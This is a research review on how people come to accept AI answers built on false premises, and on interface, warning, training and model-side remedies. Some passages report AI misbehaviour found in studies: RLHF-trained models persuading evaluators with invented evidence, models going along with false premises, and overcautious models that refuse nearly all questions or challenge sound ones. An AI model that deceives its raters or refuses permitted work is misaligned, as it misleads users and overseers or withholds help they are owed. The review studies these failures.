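Eleftheriou and colleagues tested three designs of their own on 85 people, who studied an academic concept and solved a logic puzzle. One design offered "future-self explanations", after students had said in interviews that they would like to talk to a more knowledgeable version of themselves. Another contrasted different approaches, and the third gave guided hints. People with a standard chatbot felt they understood the material well but learned the least. Hints produced the most learning. The future-self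 explanations made people's sense of their own understanding most accurate, but required more work.

These results concern learning rather than whether people detect errors, and someone can learn a false fact thoroughly. But the results support the idea that a complete, easily read answer makes people overestimate what they know. The owner makes the same kind of mistake when she is confident in a date she can't justify.

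Users can also ask a chatbot for counterarguments themselves. In the second half of the first study by Kim and colleagues, participants repeated their questions with follow-up prompts of their choice, such as asking why the answer might be wrong or requesting sources or a step-by-step explanation. They kept the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Much of the rise was probably justified, because ChatGPT had answered most of the questions correctly. Kim and colleagues did not report separate results for prompts that challenged an answer, so those may have worked differently from the rest.

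Questions may prompt checking better than statements do. Eleftheriou and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Danry and others, in which people became better at spotting flaws in reasoning when the AI phrased its explanations as questions. That result concerns faulty inferences, though, rather than false premises. Asking the owner "Does March 2030 follow from a six-year period?" would lead her to check the addition again, while asking "Have you confirmed that the period is six years?" would lead her to check the premise.

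A design built on the second kind of question would list the assumptions behind an answer. The assistant could write that, to reach its date, it assumed that the limitation period is six years, that the period starts with the breach, and that the contract sets no shorter deadline. It could then ask the owner which of these she has confirmed, and she would have to answer that she has confirmed none.

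Older research on reading gives some reason to expect this to help. As described earlier, people caught more false details in main clauses than in subordinate ones, and direct questions about an object misled them less often than questions that presupposed it. A list would take "six years" out of its "because" clause and present it as a separate claim. But the participants in those experiments had relevant knowledge or had watched a film of the event, so the owner would also need a link or telephone number next to each item.

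None of the experiments by Kim, Spatharioti, Ashktorab, Bo, Eleftheriou and their colleagues included a list of assumptions, so its value can only be inferred from other designs. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared a single recommendation, based on several kinds of data, with a version that split the advice into its parts. People who saw the parts were less likely to override wrong advice. Parts of a recommendation are not the same as assumptions, but the result is a reason for caution, because showing more of what lies behind an answer can evidently make it more persuasive.

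A list's usefulness would also depend on which assumptions the model included. A model that treats the six-year limitation period as obvious might leave it out and mention only remote possibilities, such as a change in the law next year. The owner could then check every item and still miss the false assumption. If the list had eight assumptions, she might tick them all without reading. The designer would have to put first the assumptions that would do the most harm if they were false. In her case, the limitation period should come before the choice of court.

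### Time and annoyance

All of these designs take users extra time, whether the answer is right or wrong. In the experiment with Theta, people took 2.1 minutes per question when they opened a link and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. If one answer in 20 were wrong, a user who always opened links would spend about 20 extra minutes for each wrong answer, and the results for clicking suggest that she would often follow the wrong answer anyway. Implicit answers also took longer. In the experiment with the jars, people who got them spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt, as people who saw the advice unchanged.

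People notice the effort these designs require. One participant in Ashktorab and colleagues' study complained that editing someone else's text is always easier than starting from scratch. Another said the highlighting nearly always missed the passage with the answer. In Bo and colleagues' study, highlighting lowered people's ratings of how accurate and helpful the advice was and how confident it made them. The participants choosing cars rated the highlighted and plain versions about equally, perhaps because a few coloured numbers are easier to read than a paragraph with a lot of pink highlighting.

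Ratings also give companies a poor incentive, because users can prefer a design that misleads them. In the first car experiment, people rated their experience with the AI assistant 4.4 out of 5 and with the search engine 3.1, although the assistant had led about half of them to the wrong car in the last task. They considered the two equally reliable.

Ashktorab and colleagues propose using forcing functions only when the AI's confidence is low. This would save users much effort, but it would miss errors the model makes with high confidence, which may include the six-year limitation period. A designer could instead use forcing functions based on how much an error would harm the user. Even without detecting that the limitation period is wrong, the assistant could recognise that a filing deadline matters more than a choice between two notebooks. It could ask the owner to open the statute before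 she relies on the date, but recommend a notebook without interrupting her.

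## Warnings and training for users

An interface that prompts the owner to check answers helps her only while she is using it, but she can apply what she has learned about AI to any chatbot. She might have read that AI can make mistakes, or heard that it often gets legal deadlines wrong because they differ from place to place. Or someone might have shown her how to find the limitation period in the statute that governs her contract.

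These lessons affect different parts of the checking rule, under which a check is worth making if p × d × L > c. A general warning raises her estimate of p, the chance that a premise is false, for every claim. Knowing where AI tends to fail raises p for the six-year figure and leaves it low for most other claims. Knowing how to check raises d, the chance that a check finds the error, and probably lowers c, the effort a check takes.

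### "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

ChatGPT has long shown its users the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested it on 186 fourth-year medical students. For each of three cases, the students chose between two diagnoses and then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct. Only some students saw the warning with the explanation, but all of them could then change their diagnosis.

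Students switched 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it, but the margin of error is so wide that the warning could have halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them.

The students also gave ChatGPT's advice about half the weight that people typically give an adviser in such experiments, so a warning had little reliance to reduce. Kıyak and colleagues had written each case to fit both diagnoses, so less switching would not have meant fewer mistakes. The trial measured how far people follow an AI's answer, not whether they accept wrong answers or false premises.

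Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested the same seven-word warning on people who had read a one-sided ChatGPT article arguing for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as the claim that lower taxes on companies and high earners would help all of society. Those who saw the warning after the article agreed with the article's position as much as those who saw no warning, and trusted AI about as much.

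Short warnings can help. Bo and colleagues found that people were better at telling right advice from wrong on logic questions when the advice included a reminder to verify it.

### Explaining why AI can mislead

A longer text can explain why AI makes mistakes. Psychologists call this inoculation when people read the explanation before the false material. In their first experiment, with 603 people in the US, Spearing and colleagues gave one group a 174-word passage saying that AI systems reproduce biases in their training data and cannot tell accurate from inaccurate information. The passage lowered people's trust in AI-generated information but did not measurably change how much the article they then read influenced them.

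The second experiment, with 620 people, is closer to a test of false premises. The new article contained seven misleading arguments, many based on invented evidence. One cited a nonexistent Professor Michael Roberts, who had supposedly shown at a nonexistent conference that tax incentives for technology startups raised innovation and patent filings by 30%. Participants again rated conclusions about economic policy, so the experiment measured the influence of the false premises but not whether people believed the professor existed.

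Some participants read a longer inoculation before the article, warning that AI can invent statistics, quotations and experts. Others read the article first, then a 77-word correction that described the article's evidence as largely incorrect and listed criticisms of the theory. A third group read both the inoculation and the correction. The table shows how much each approach reduced agreement with the article's position, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's ratings spread around the average. The last figure is calculated from the paper's test statistics.

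| What participants read | Reduction in the article's influence |
|---|---|
| Inoculation before the article | 0.25 |
| Correction after the article | 0.36 |
| Both | about 0.65 |

The inoculation's effect could be due to chance, and Spearing and colleagues describe it as largely ineffective by itself. But the inoculation may have helped a little whether or not a correction followed. This fits the numbers better, because the effect of both texts together is roughly the sum of their separate effects. With about 100 people in each group, an experiment would detect an effect of 0.25 less than half the time.

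*Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation*, a preprint, supports this reading. Its 400 participants read either a neutral article or a misleading AI-generated one about the dangers of nanoparticles in sunscreen. An explanation of how AI can mislead reduced both trust in AI and the article's effect on beliefs. Adding an educational activity reduced both further, but people who did the activity still believed more of the false claims than people who had never read them.

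General doubt about AI did not help these readers spot which claims were false. Spearing and colleagues suggest that their participants knew too little about economics to find the flaws. The owner would have the same problem if she distrusted the assistant but had never looked up a limitation period.

### Warnings when the evidence is on the screen

The most favourable results for warnings come from a task that people could do without AI. In Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, participants played doctors diagnosing a fictional disease from pictures of tissue. A sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, or the reverse, depending on the version of the task. An AI labelled 60 samples and mislabelled ten, all with the same mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 samples without the AI, to test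 whether they had learned to repeat its mistake.

In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. The other two experiments, with 198 and 243 people, used a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. The table shows how often participants misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong. Figures for the second experiment are averages of two versions of the task.

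| Experiment | Group | AI on | AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No accuracy information | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | Warning, but no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute recommend stating an AI's error rate rather than its accuracy. Their data only weakly support this, because the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ reliably. They also describe earlier experiments by Kim and Song, in which stating either figure made people less willing to accept an AI's recommendations, with no difference between the two.

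The general warning clearly helped in the second experiment but not in the third, which used the same wording. While the AI was on, warned participants in the third experiment did barely better than unwarned ones, and both groups made many more errors than people without AI. After the AI was turned off, unwarned participants still differed reliably from people who had never had AI, but warned participants did not. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning worked, but the difference between warned and unwarned participants was not statistically reliable.

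Averaging the two experiments, weighted by group size, gives a fairer estimate. With the AI on, warned participants misclassified about 24% of these samples and unwarned participants about 32%. With it off, the figures were 14% and 26%. This kind of warning probably helps somewhat in this task, but people who received it still did far worse with the faulty AI than they would have alone.

Most participants did not need a warning to know that the AI made mistakes. In the third experiment, 81% of the unwarned group with AI said they had noticed errors, and their average estimate of the error rate was 19%, close to the true 17%. In the first experiment, the group given no accuracy information estimated the error rate best but still followed the largest number of wrong labels. People can know quite accurately how often an AI is wrong and still fail to use that knowledge when judging a particular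 answer.

The warnings did not make people reject correct labels, but this task could hardly have shown such harm, because participants who ignored the AI completely would still have classified most samples correctly. In a harder task, people who distrusted the AI might have missed useful advice. Vicente and Matute mention research by Gaba and others in which a bias warning made people less likely to trust a fair model.

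All three experiments tested wrong answers that a doubtful participant could catch by looking at the colours again, but the owner can't catch her false premise that way.

### Why the results differ

The studies varied the task, the wording and the timing all at once, which makes it hard to say which of them mattered.

| Study | Warning | When people read it | What a doubtful person could check on the page | Effect on reliance |
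|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kıyak and colleagues | Seven words | With the advice | The case, which fitted both diagnoses | None detected |
| Spearing and colleagues, first experiment | Seven words | After the article | Nothing | None detected |
| Spearing and colleagues, both experiments | One or more paragraphs of explanation | Before the article | Nothing | None in the first, perhaps a small one in the second |
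| *Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation* | Explanation, with or without an activity | Before the article | Probably nothing | Reduced, more so with the activity |
| Vicente and Matute | An error rate or two sentences on fallibility | Before the task | The colours of the cells | Reduced in the first two experiments, unclear in the third |

The timing of a warning may matter. The warnings that reduced reliance in these studies all came before the AI's material, when people could still read it with suspicion. Someone warned afterwards has to undo conclusions she has already drawn, which the continued influence effect makes difficult. But the inoculation in the first trickle-down experiment also came before the material, and it had no detectable effect.

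In the same experiment, a paragraph about biased training data did no better than a seven-word warning. The inoculation that may have worked described invented experts and statistics, which were exactly what the next article contained, so its content probably mattered more than its length.

The most likely explanation is that the results depended on whether people could act on their doubts. People looking at coloured cells had the evidence in front of them, while those reading about economics or sunscreen would have had to know the subject or look elsewhere. ChatGPT's warning tells people to check, but neither experiment that used it measured whether they consulted another source.

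None of these explanations accounts for the different results of the second and third tissue experiments, which had nearly identical tasks, wording and timing. While the AI was on, the warning reduced errors by about 13 percentage points in one experiment and 3 in the other. Some of the apparent conflict between studies is therefore probably due to chance.

### Teaching people where AI fails

A general warning gives the owner no reason to check one claim before another. Suppose the assistant's answer contains 20 factual claims, only the one about the limitation period is false, and she has time to check two. If she picks at random, she has a 10% chance of finding the error. If she knows that rules that vary by place are risky, and four of the claims are about such rules, checking two of those gives her a 50% chance.

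In 2023, Cabrera and others gave people descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail, and tested the effect on three kinds of task. According to a review by Blanchard and colleagues, the descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately. The reviewers consider such targeted information more promising than general warnings, but they call the evidence limited. The experiment dealt with errors in an AI's output, not false premises inside a longer argument.

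Another approach is to make an explanation sound only as certain as the model is. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which matching a model's explanations to its internal confidence narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy. Like colour highlighting, this helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes that AI literacy efforts include plain reports of how a model is likely to behave. Developers already publish benchmark scores, but a user can't tell from a score of 85% on a general knowledge test whether to trust a filing deadline the model gives. The paper also suggests correcting specific misconceptions, such as the belief that a model's explanation accurately describes how it reached its answer. The paper does not test these proposals.

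Descriptions of failures also go out of date. Someone who learned in 2023 that ChatGPT invents dissents by famous judges would now be watching for a mistake that newer versions make less often. She might also be less careful about mistakes the description leaves out. If the owner's list of risky topics included invented court cases but not limitation periods, she could check every case name in the answer and still trust the six-year period without checking it.

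### Courses and practice

Even long courses leave people vulnerable to an AI's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which every doctor had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors assessed six fictional patients and could consult GPT-4o if they wished. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the GPT-4o suggestions for one group, while the other group received suggestions without errors.

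Doctors in the group whose model output contained errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), an announcement of a talk, puts the difference at 14 percentage points. About 70% of the doctors consulted the model, so if the errors affected only those doctors, their scores were about 20 points lower on average.

Both groups had AI, so part of that gap may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course helped. The planted errors concerned diagnosis, so the trial is mainly evidence about wrong answers.

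KAUST also credits an AI literacy programme with raising diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points, but that figure appears to come from a trial that did not compare trained doctors with untrained ones. Akhtar (2025), in *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, registered a trial in which all the doctors would first complete at least ten hours of training on ChatGPT, including how to evaluate its output. The researchers planned to vary whether the doctors could use the model, so a gain would show the value of access for trained doctors.

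Studies of school and university lessons seem to disagree. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy lesson improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. It cites a 2025 preprint, *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. Both findings could be true, because a student may regulate her use better, by planning her questions more carefully and asking for more explanations, and still accept a wrong answer at the end.

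A lesson can also raise suspicion without improving judgement. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) distinguish truth discrimination, the ability to tell true statements from false ones, from deception bias, a tendency to judge statements false. Suppose a class accepts 80% of false claims and 90% of true ones before a lesson, and 60% and 70% afterwards. The class now accepts fewer false claims but discriminates no better, because its acceptance of true claims fell by the same amount.

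Practice with planted errors might work better than a lecture, because people would learn what an error looks like before they have to notice one. The evidence for this is indirect. The educational activity in the sunscreen study strengthened the inoculation, and Vicente and Matute cite experiments in which people who saw an AI fail at the start followed its advice less afterwards. For this reason, they kept the AI's errors out of the first ten samples in their own study. They also note that a bad first impression can put people off using AI at all.

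Feedback during practice may help people distinguish good advice from bad. Payments and feedback together helped Shaw and Nave's participants do so, but the experiment measured their performance while the feedback continued. It therefore doesn't show whether the improvement would last after training, when employees return to jobs where nobody marks their answers.

Training against counterfactual bias would have to plant the error in a premise. A trainer could give the owner an answer that correctly calculates a deadline from the wrong limitation period and ask her to find the mistake. An exercise that she could pass by spotting a miscalculated date or a contradiction would train her to catch the wrong kind of mistake. She would need to list the facts that the conclusion depends on, choose the one that would harm her most if it were false, and check it against a source other than the chatbot.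 The trained doctors in the trial kept making errors after their course, but the trial did not establish whether they had checked more often, checked the wrong things or never felt the need to check.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act applies to providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them in their work. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI replaced the article's text in July 2026. Under the new version, quoted in a 9am.works guide for freelancers, both groups "shall take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff" and of others who operate or use AI systems on their behalf.

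Legislators adopted the amendment on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. The law firm Abreu Advogados explains in *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* that organisations no longer have to ensure a specific level of literacy. *EU AI Act* (2026), from the AI education platform KI-Campus, stresses that the duty itself remains mandatory.

If the owner's firm were in the EU, she would be a deployer and would have to support her employees' AI literacy. The quoted wording does not specify what they should be able to do. She might try to comply by telling them that chatbots make mistakes, but that lesson has the weakest evidence.

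Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as some of those used in education, asylum decisions and criminal proceedings. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) analyses the article's original text, which requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system "to remain aware" of automation bias. The text describes this bias as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier provision of EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary skills.

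These duties do not apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. An ordinary chatbot that answers a business owner's question about a deadline would probably not count as high-risk.

Laux and Ruschemeier object that the duty to enable awareness falls only on providers, while some causes of automation bias, such as how an organisation arranges the work, originate with deployers. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that an overseer relied too much on a system usually requires knowing what the right decision would have been, and in many cases nobody knows. They propose that the technical standards now in preparation refer to current research on automation bias.

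The tissue experiments also suggest that a duty of awareness may not stop people from accepting an AI's errors. Many participants knew that the AI made mistakes, and some could estimate how often, yet they still followed its wrong labels. An overseer could be fully aware of automation bias and still approve a bad recommendation, particularly if she has no time to check it and no source to check it against.

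## Training models to correct and flag false premises

The firm's owner could have kept her claim, even without suspecting an error, if the assistant had given the right limitation period or told her that six years was a guess. Developers can train models to do either. A correction removes the false premise before anyone reads it, but the model must have learned the right figure or be able to find it. To flag a premise, the model only has to recognise its own uncertainty and tell the reader to check, but the doubtful premise stays in the text and the flag is useless if the reader ignores it.

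Most research on correction concerns false premises in the user's question (contra-factual bias). This research would help the owner more if she had typed "my six-year limitation period" herself than if the model had made the figure up.

### Training on questions with false premises

*CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) contains the Reddit questions described earlier, with a correction for each false presupposition. Models tested on these questions identified presuppositions moderately well but struggled to judge their truth, largely because they could not find the relevant evidence. The FalseQA dataset (Hu and others, 2023) also includes questions with sound premises.

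Developers use such data for fine-tuning, which means adjusting an existing model with new examples. The process usually goes like this:

1. Take a true fact and change one detail to make it false. *Judge Before Answer* (2025) automates this for models that answer questions about images.
2. Write one question that presupposes the false version and another that presupposes the true one.
3. Write a target answer for each. The answer to the first question points out the mistake and gives the correct fact, while the answer to the second simply answers it.
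4. Adjust the model until it is more likely to produce the target answers.
5. Test it on new questions of both types.

Questions with true premises are as important in training as questions with false ones. If every training question about limitation periods had a false premise, a model could score perfectly by objecting to every mention of a limitation period.

Something like this seems to have happened in *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, which followed the FalseQA recipe to fine-tune a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions based on myths about cancer. Before training, the model properly corrected 1% of the false premises. Afterwards it corrected 89%, but it also objected to all the sound questions about cancer.

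The cancer dataset had no example answers for its sound questions, so the researchers took sound training questions from a different dataset. Every cancer question in the training data therefore had a false premise. When the researchers also gave the fine-tuned model all the background documents for each question, it corrected only 8% of the false premises and still objected to all the sound questions.

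Rewarding caution directly can go wrong in the same way. In reinforcement learning, each reply a model gives receives a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) gave a search agent, a model that looks things up before it answers, a small fixed reward for refusing. A reward of 0.05 was enough to make one agent refuse 99.9% of questions.

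An agent that had some earlier training did better. With a reward of 0.20, it refused 40% of questions, and the share of its answers that were correct rose from 61% to 78%. But the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 59% to 47%. This experiment tested refusing to answer, not correcting premises.

### Counting false alarms

A good test therefore reports both how often a model corrects false premises and how often it challenges sound ones. The table shows both rates for Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model from Google, on the cancer questions in *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*. A model graded the replies from 1 to 5. A false premise counts as corrected if the reply got a 4 or 5, and a sound premise counts as challenged if the reply got a 1 or 2.

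| Method | False premises corrected | Sound questions challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 29% | 0% |
| Instructions tuned on false-premise questions only | 97% | 75% |
| Instructions tuned on both types | 50% | 3% |
| Listing each premise and checking it, with web search | 67% | 37% |

For the methods in the two middle rows, software repeatedly rewrote the model's standing instructions and kept the versions that scored best. A developer who looked only at the first column would choose the second method, even though it challenges three quarters of reasonable questions.

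The best choice depends on how common false premises are. The researchers labelled 100 questions from real ChatGPT conversations and found false premises in about 13. At that rate, asking 100 questions plainly would leave about nine false premises uncorrected. Listing and checking the premises would correct five more but challenge 32 sound questions, or between six and seven false alarms for each extra correction. Instructions tuned on both types of question would correct about three more and raise about three false alarms.

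Catching a wrong filing deadline may justify six or seven false alarms, but catching a mistake about a film does not. The paper concludes that asking the plain question is best overall, which is true if a false alarm is as bad as a missed false premise. It also notes that false premises may be more common in law and medicine, where people know less about what they are asking.

### Why the checks fail

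One approach is for the model to extract each premise from the question, judge whether it is true, and then either answer the question or correct the user. The judging step causes most of the problems. When researchers supplied the premises already extracted, Gemini 3 Flash with web search recognised 96% of the false premises about cancer but accepted only 31% of the true ones. It did better on simple facts about well-known people and things, accepting 76% of the true premises.

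The models tended to reject premises they could not confirm. Retrieved documents helped only in limited amounts. The small model Llama-3-8B accepted 22% of the true cancer premises with no passages, 42% with four selected passages, and 16% with every available passage. Letting Gemini reason at length before judging made it reject more true premises.

A model that checked the owner's correct three-year period this way might fail to find the right statute and tell her she was mistaken.

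Simply telling a model to look for false assumptions has a similar effect. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Llama-3.1-8B with no special instruction openly challenged none of the false premises in a sample of the forum questions. When the prompt told it to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound ones. For example, it wrongly told one user that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic.

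The same paper tested a more selective method. It used a probe, a small program that estimates something from a model's internal activity, in this case whether the question has a false premise. The model received the challenge instruction only when the probe indicated a likely false premise. It challenged 42% of false premises and 14% of sound ones. If a quarter of questions have a false premise, as in the forum data, half of its challenges would be justified, compared with 30% when it always received the instruction.

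A justified challenge can still contain a wrong correction. When Llama always received the instruction, an automatic check confirmed only about half of its challenges to false premises as correct, though some of the rest may have been right but worded differently from the reference answer. If the assistant rightly told the owner that six years was wrong but wrongly said the period was two, she would look into it, but she might also give up a claim she still had time to file.

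Another method compares a model's answers to differently framed versions of a question. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (Kim and Torr, 2025) gives the example of MSG, a flavour enhancer. Someone could ask what evidence supports the view that small doses are harmful, or what evidence challenges it. The framing alone can change how accurate the answer is.

Kim and Torr measure how the model's internal activity differs between such pairs of prompts. They then run the model several times on the user's question, pushing its activity towards one framing or the other by different amounts, and combine the results. They vary the amount because a push that balances one question may be too weak or too strong for another. They report that this makes answers more robust and matches or beats debate between several copies of a model, with far less computation.

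This should help when a question's wording leads a model away from something it has learned, but it won't help if the model has learned the wrong figure.

### When the model has the right fact

A model can go along with a false premise even when it has learned the right fact, as the test of Minerva-7B showed. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false premises, first alone and then inside ordinary work requests that described a task, specified the output and discouraged extra comments. For example, the owner might ask for a one-page letter to her customer that mentions her six-year period.

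| Model | Corrected when alone | Corrected inside a task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 68% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 99% | 80% |

These results probably overstate how often a single request would go wrong. Chen and colleagues wrote up to ten task versions of each premise and also report how many tries it took to produce a failure, so the second column seems closer to a worst case. The prompts also discouraged unrequested comments, so the models were partly following instructions. Newer models may behave differently. Still, most tests present each premise alone, which can make a model look much safer than it is in use.

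To restore the corrections, Chen and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity when it corrected a premise and when it complied, then calculated the average difference between the two. Adding this difference to the model's activity as it writes makes it more likely to correct the premise. With this adjustment, Qwen3.5-9B corrected the premise 58.2% of the time in cases where it had never done so before. This figure doesn't measure how often the adjusted model would object to a true premise.

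Training against sycophancy addresses a related problem. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Wei and others built training data from claims already labelled true or false, adding invented users who agreed or disagreed with them. The target answer depended only on whether the claim was true, so the model learned to ignore the user's opinion. They left out claims that the model could not judge on its own, because training on those might have taught it to guess.

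That exclusion also shows the method's limits. Training a model to state what it has learned when a user disagrees doesn't teach it facts it hasn't learned, such as the limitation period where the owner lives.

Developers can also fix the software around the model. Memory systems can store a user's misconception and drop the correction. Bensal and colleagues tried three remedies on Mem0, the system with the worst results. On science and medicine questions, the model switched from a right answer to the user's misconception 4.3% of the time. A warning that memories may be mistaken cut this to 2.4%, storing the assistant's side of the conversation to 2.2%, and storing a summary instead of short notes to 1.3%.

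The warning slightly reduced the model's ability to recall facts from long conversations, while the other two remedies slightly improved it. But when Mem0 stored the assistant's side of the conversation, it often recorded the correction as part of the user's belief. For example, it might note that the owner believes she has both six years and three years.

### Making doubt visible

When a model can't correct a premise, it can still flag it as doubtful. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and others (2025) studied how well readers recognize a model's uncertainty. Participants read a model's answers and explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, measured as the probability it assigned to its answer.

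Participants who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were right, and they separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to express low, medium or high confidence to match the models' internal confidence, both gaps narrowed.

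The study tested wrong answers, not false premises. Doubt about a whole answer may also be too vague to act on. After reading "I think you can file until March 2030," the owner might recount the years. She would know to look up the filing period if the model wrote "I am not sure that the period is six years where you live."

Like colour highlighting, honest wording works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, which may not be true for false premises in questions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* measured how often a model was less confident in its answer to a question with a false premise than in its answer to a sound one. Five small models scored 50–58%, where guessing would score 50%, while probes of their internal activity scored roughly 70–78%. Users could therefore have learned almost nothing about these premises from wording matched to the models' confidence in their answers,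 although the models' internal activity contained some of that information.

Another option is to train models to state their assumptions. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) used reinforcement learning on 120,000 questions, after removing a necessary premise from about 30% of them. As the title suggests, the model can ask for the missing fact, give an answer that depends on it, or decline. The assistant could ask where the owner lives, or write "If your limitation period is six years, you can file until March 2030." Either would draw her attention to the limitation period.

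This research concerns missing premises rather than false ones, and a model with high confidence in the six years would not flag anything as missing. The researchers also used the same definitions of good behaviour to reward the model and later to score it, so a high score partly shows that the model learned the scoring rules.

Developers have published documents on how their models should handle uncertainty. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to be no more confident than the evidence allows and to volunteer information that a user would want.

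These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, which can differ from how the models do behave. OpenAI's ranking also covers only answers, not the premises behind them. If the owner asked whether she could still sue in June 2026, "Yes, because you have six years" would be a confident right answer with a false premise.

### When raters miss the false premise

Much of a model's training depends on people's judgements. Raters compare replies or score them, a second model learns to predict their scores, and reinforcement learning makes the main model more likely to write replies that score well. Raters who don't notice a false premise won't penalize it, and they may reward it if they also prefer definite answers.

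Suppose raters give a confident reply 8 points if they see nothing wrong with it and 2 if they notice an error. A cautious reply, saying that the period depends on where the user lives, gets 6.5. The model's confident replies are wrong 30% of the time. If raters caught every error, confident replies would average 6.2 points, so training would favour cautious replies. If raters caught only one error in ten, confident replies would average 7.8, so training would favour guessing.

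*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested whether this kind of training can make models more misleading. After training on human-style feedback, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and 18.3% on programming problems. On the questions about texts, the trained models sometimes defended wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. Invented evidence is a false premise for the answer it supports, although the study scored the answers rather than the evidence. The evaluators had only a few minutes per task, so people with more time might have caught more errors.

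More time did not solve the problem in a later study. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answers, which they knew were usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online without AI.

Their final answers were right 73–74% of the time, no better than GPT-4's 75%. On average, their research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong, though by a smaller amount. One participant said that nothing they found "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI." The owner could make the same mistake by reading general pages about contract law that never mention a limitation period.

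Half of the participants also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer, but the list did not help. Experts reviewed the lists for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong and judged that only 39% of the suggestions would point a non-expert towards the right answer.

Showing people arguments for both possible answers was more promising. The longer version of *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment with 192 people, in which reading both sets of arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong. Their overall accuracy was still no better than the model's.

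Both experiments tested wrong answers, and the participants weren't rating answers to train a model. But they did the same kind of work as raters, under better conditions than many raters have. If people can't reliably find a wrong answer when they are looking for one, they seem unlikely to find a false premise that the answer takes for granted.

Training on planted errors partly avoids this problem. The people who build the data know which facts they changed, so nobody has to spot the errors afterwards. But the model trains only on errors that someone thought to plant.

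### Fewer errors and less checking

Suppose all this training works and models make far fewer mistakes. Users may then check less, so a larger share of the remaining mistakes would get through. Whether they end up worse off depends on

uncaught errors = error rate × (1 − share of errors that users catch)

Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of premises wrong, and users check 40% of premises and spot 80% of the false ones they check. They catch 32% of the errors, which leaves 3.4% of all premises false and uncaught. If a better model gets only 1% wrong and users check just 5% of premises, with the same 80% success rate, they catch 4% of the errors, but fewer than 1% of all premises are false and uncaught. Users are much better off with the second model, even though they miss nearly all of its errors.

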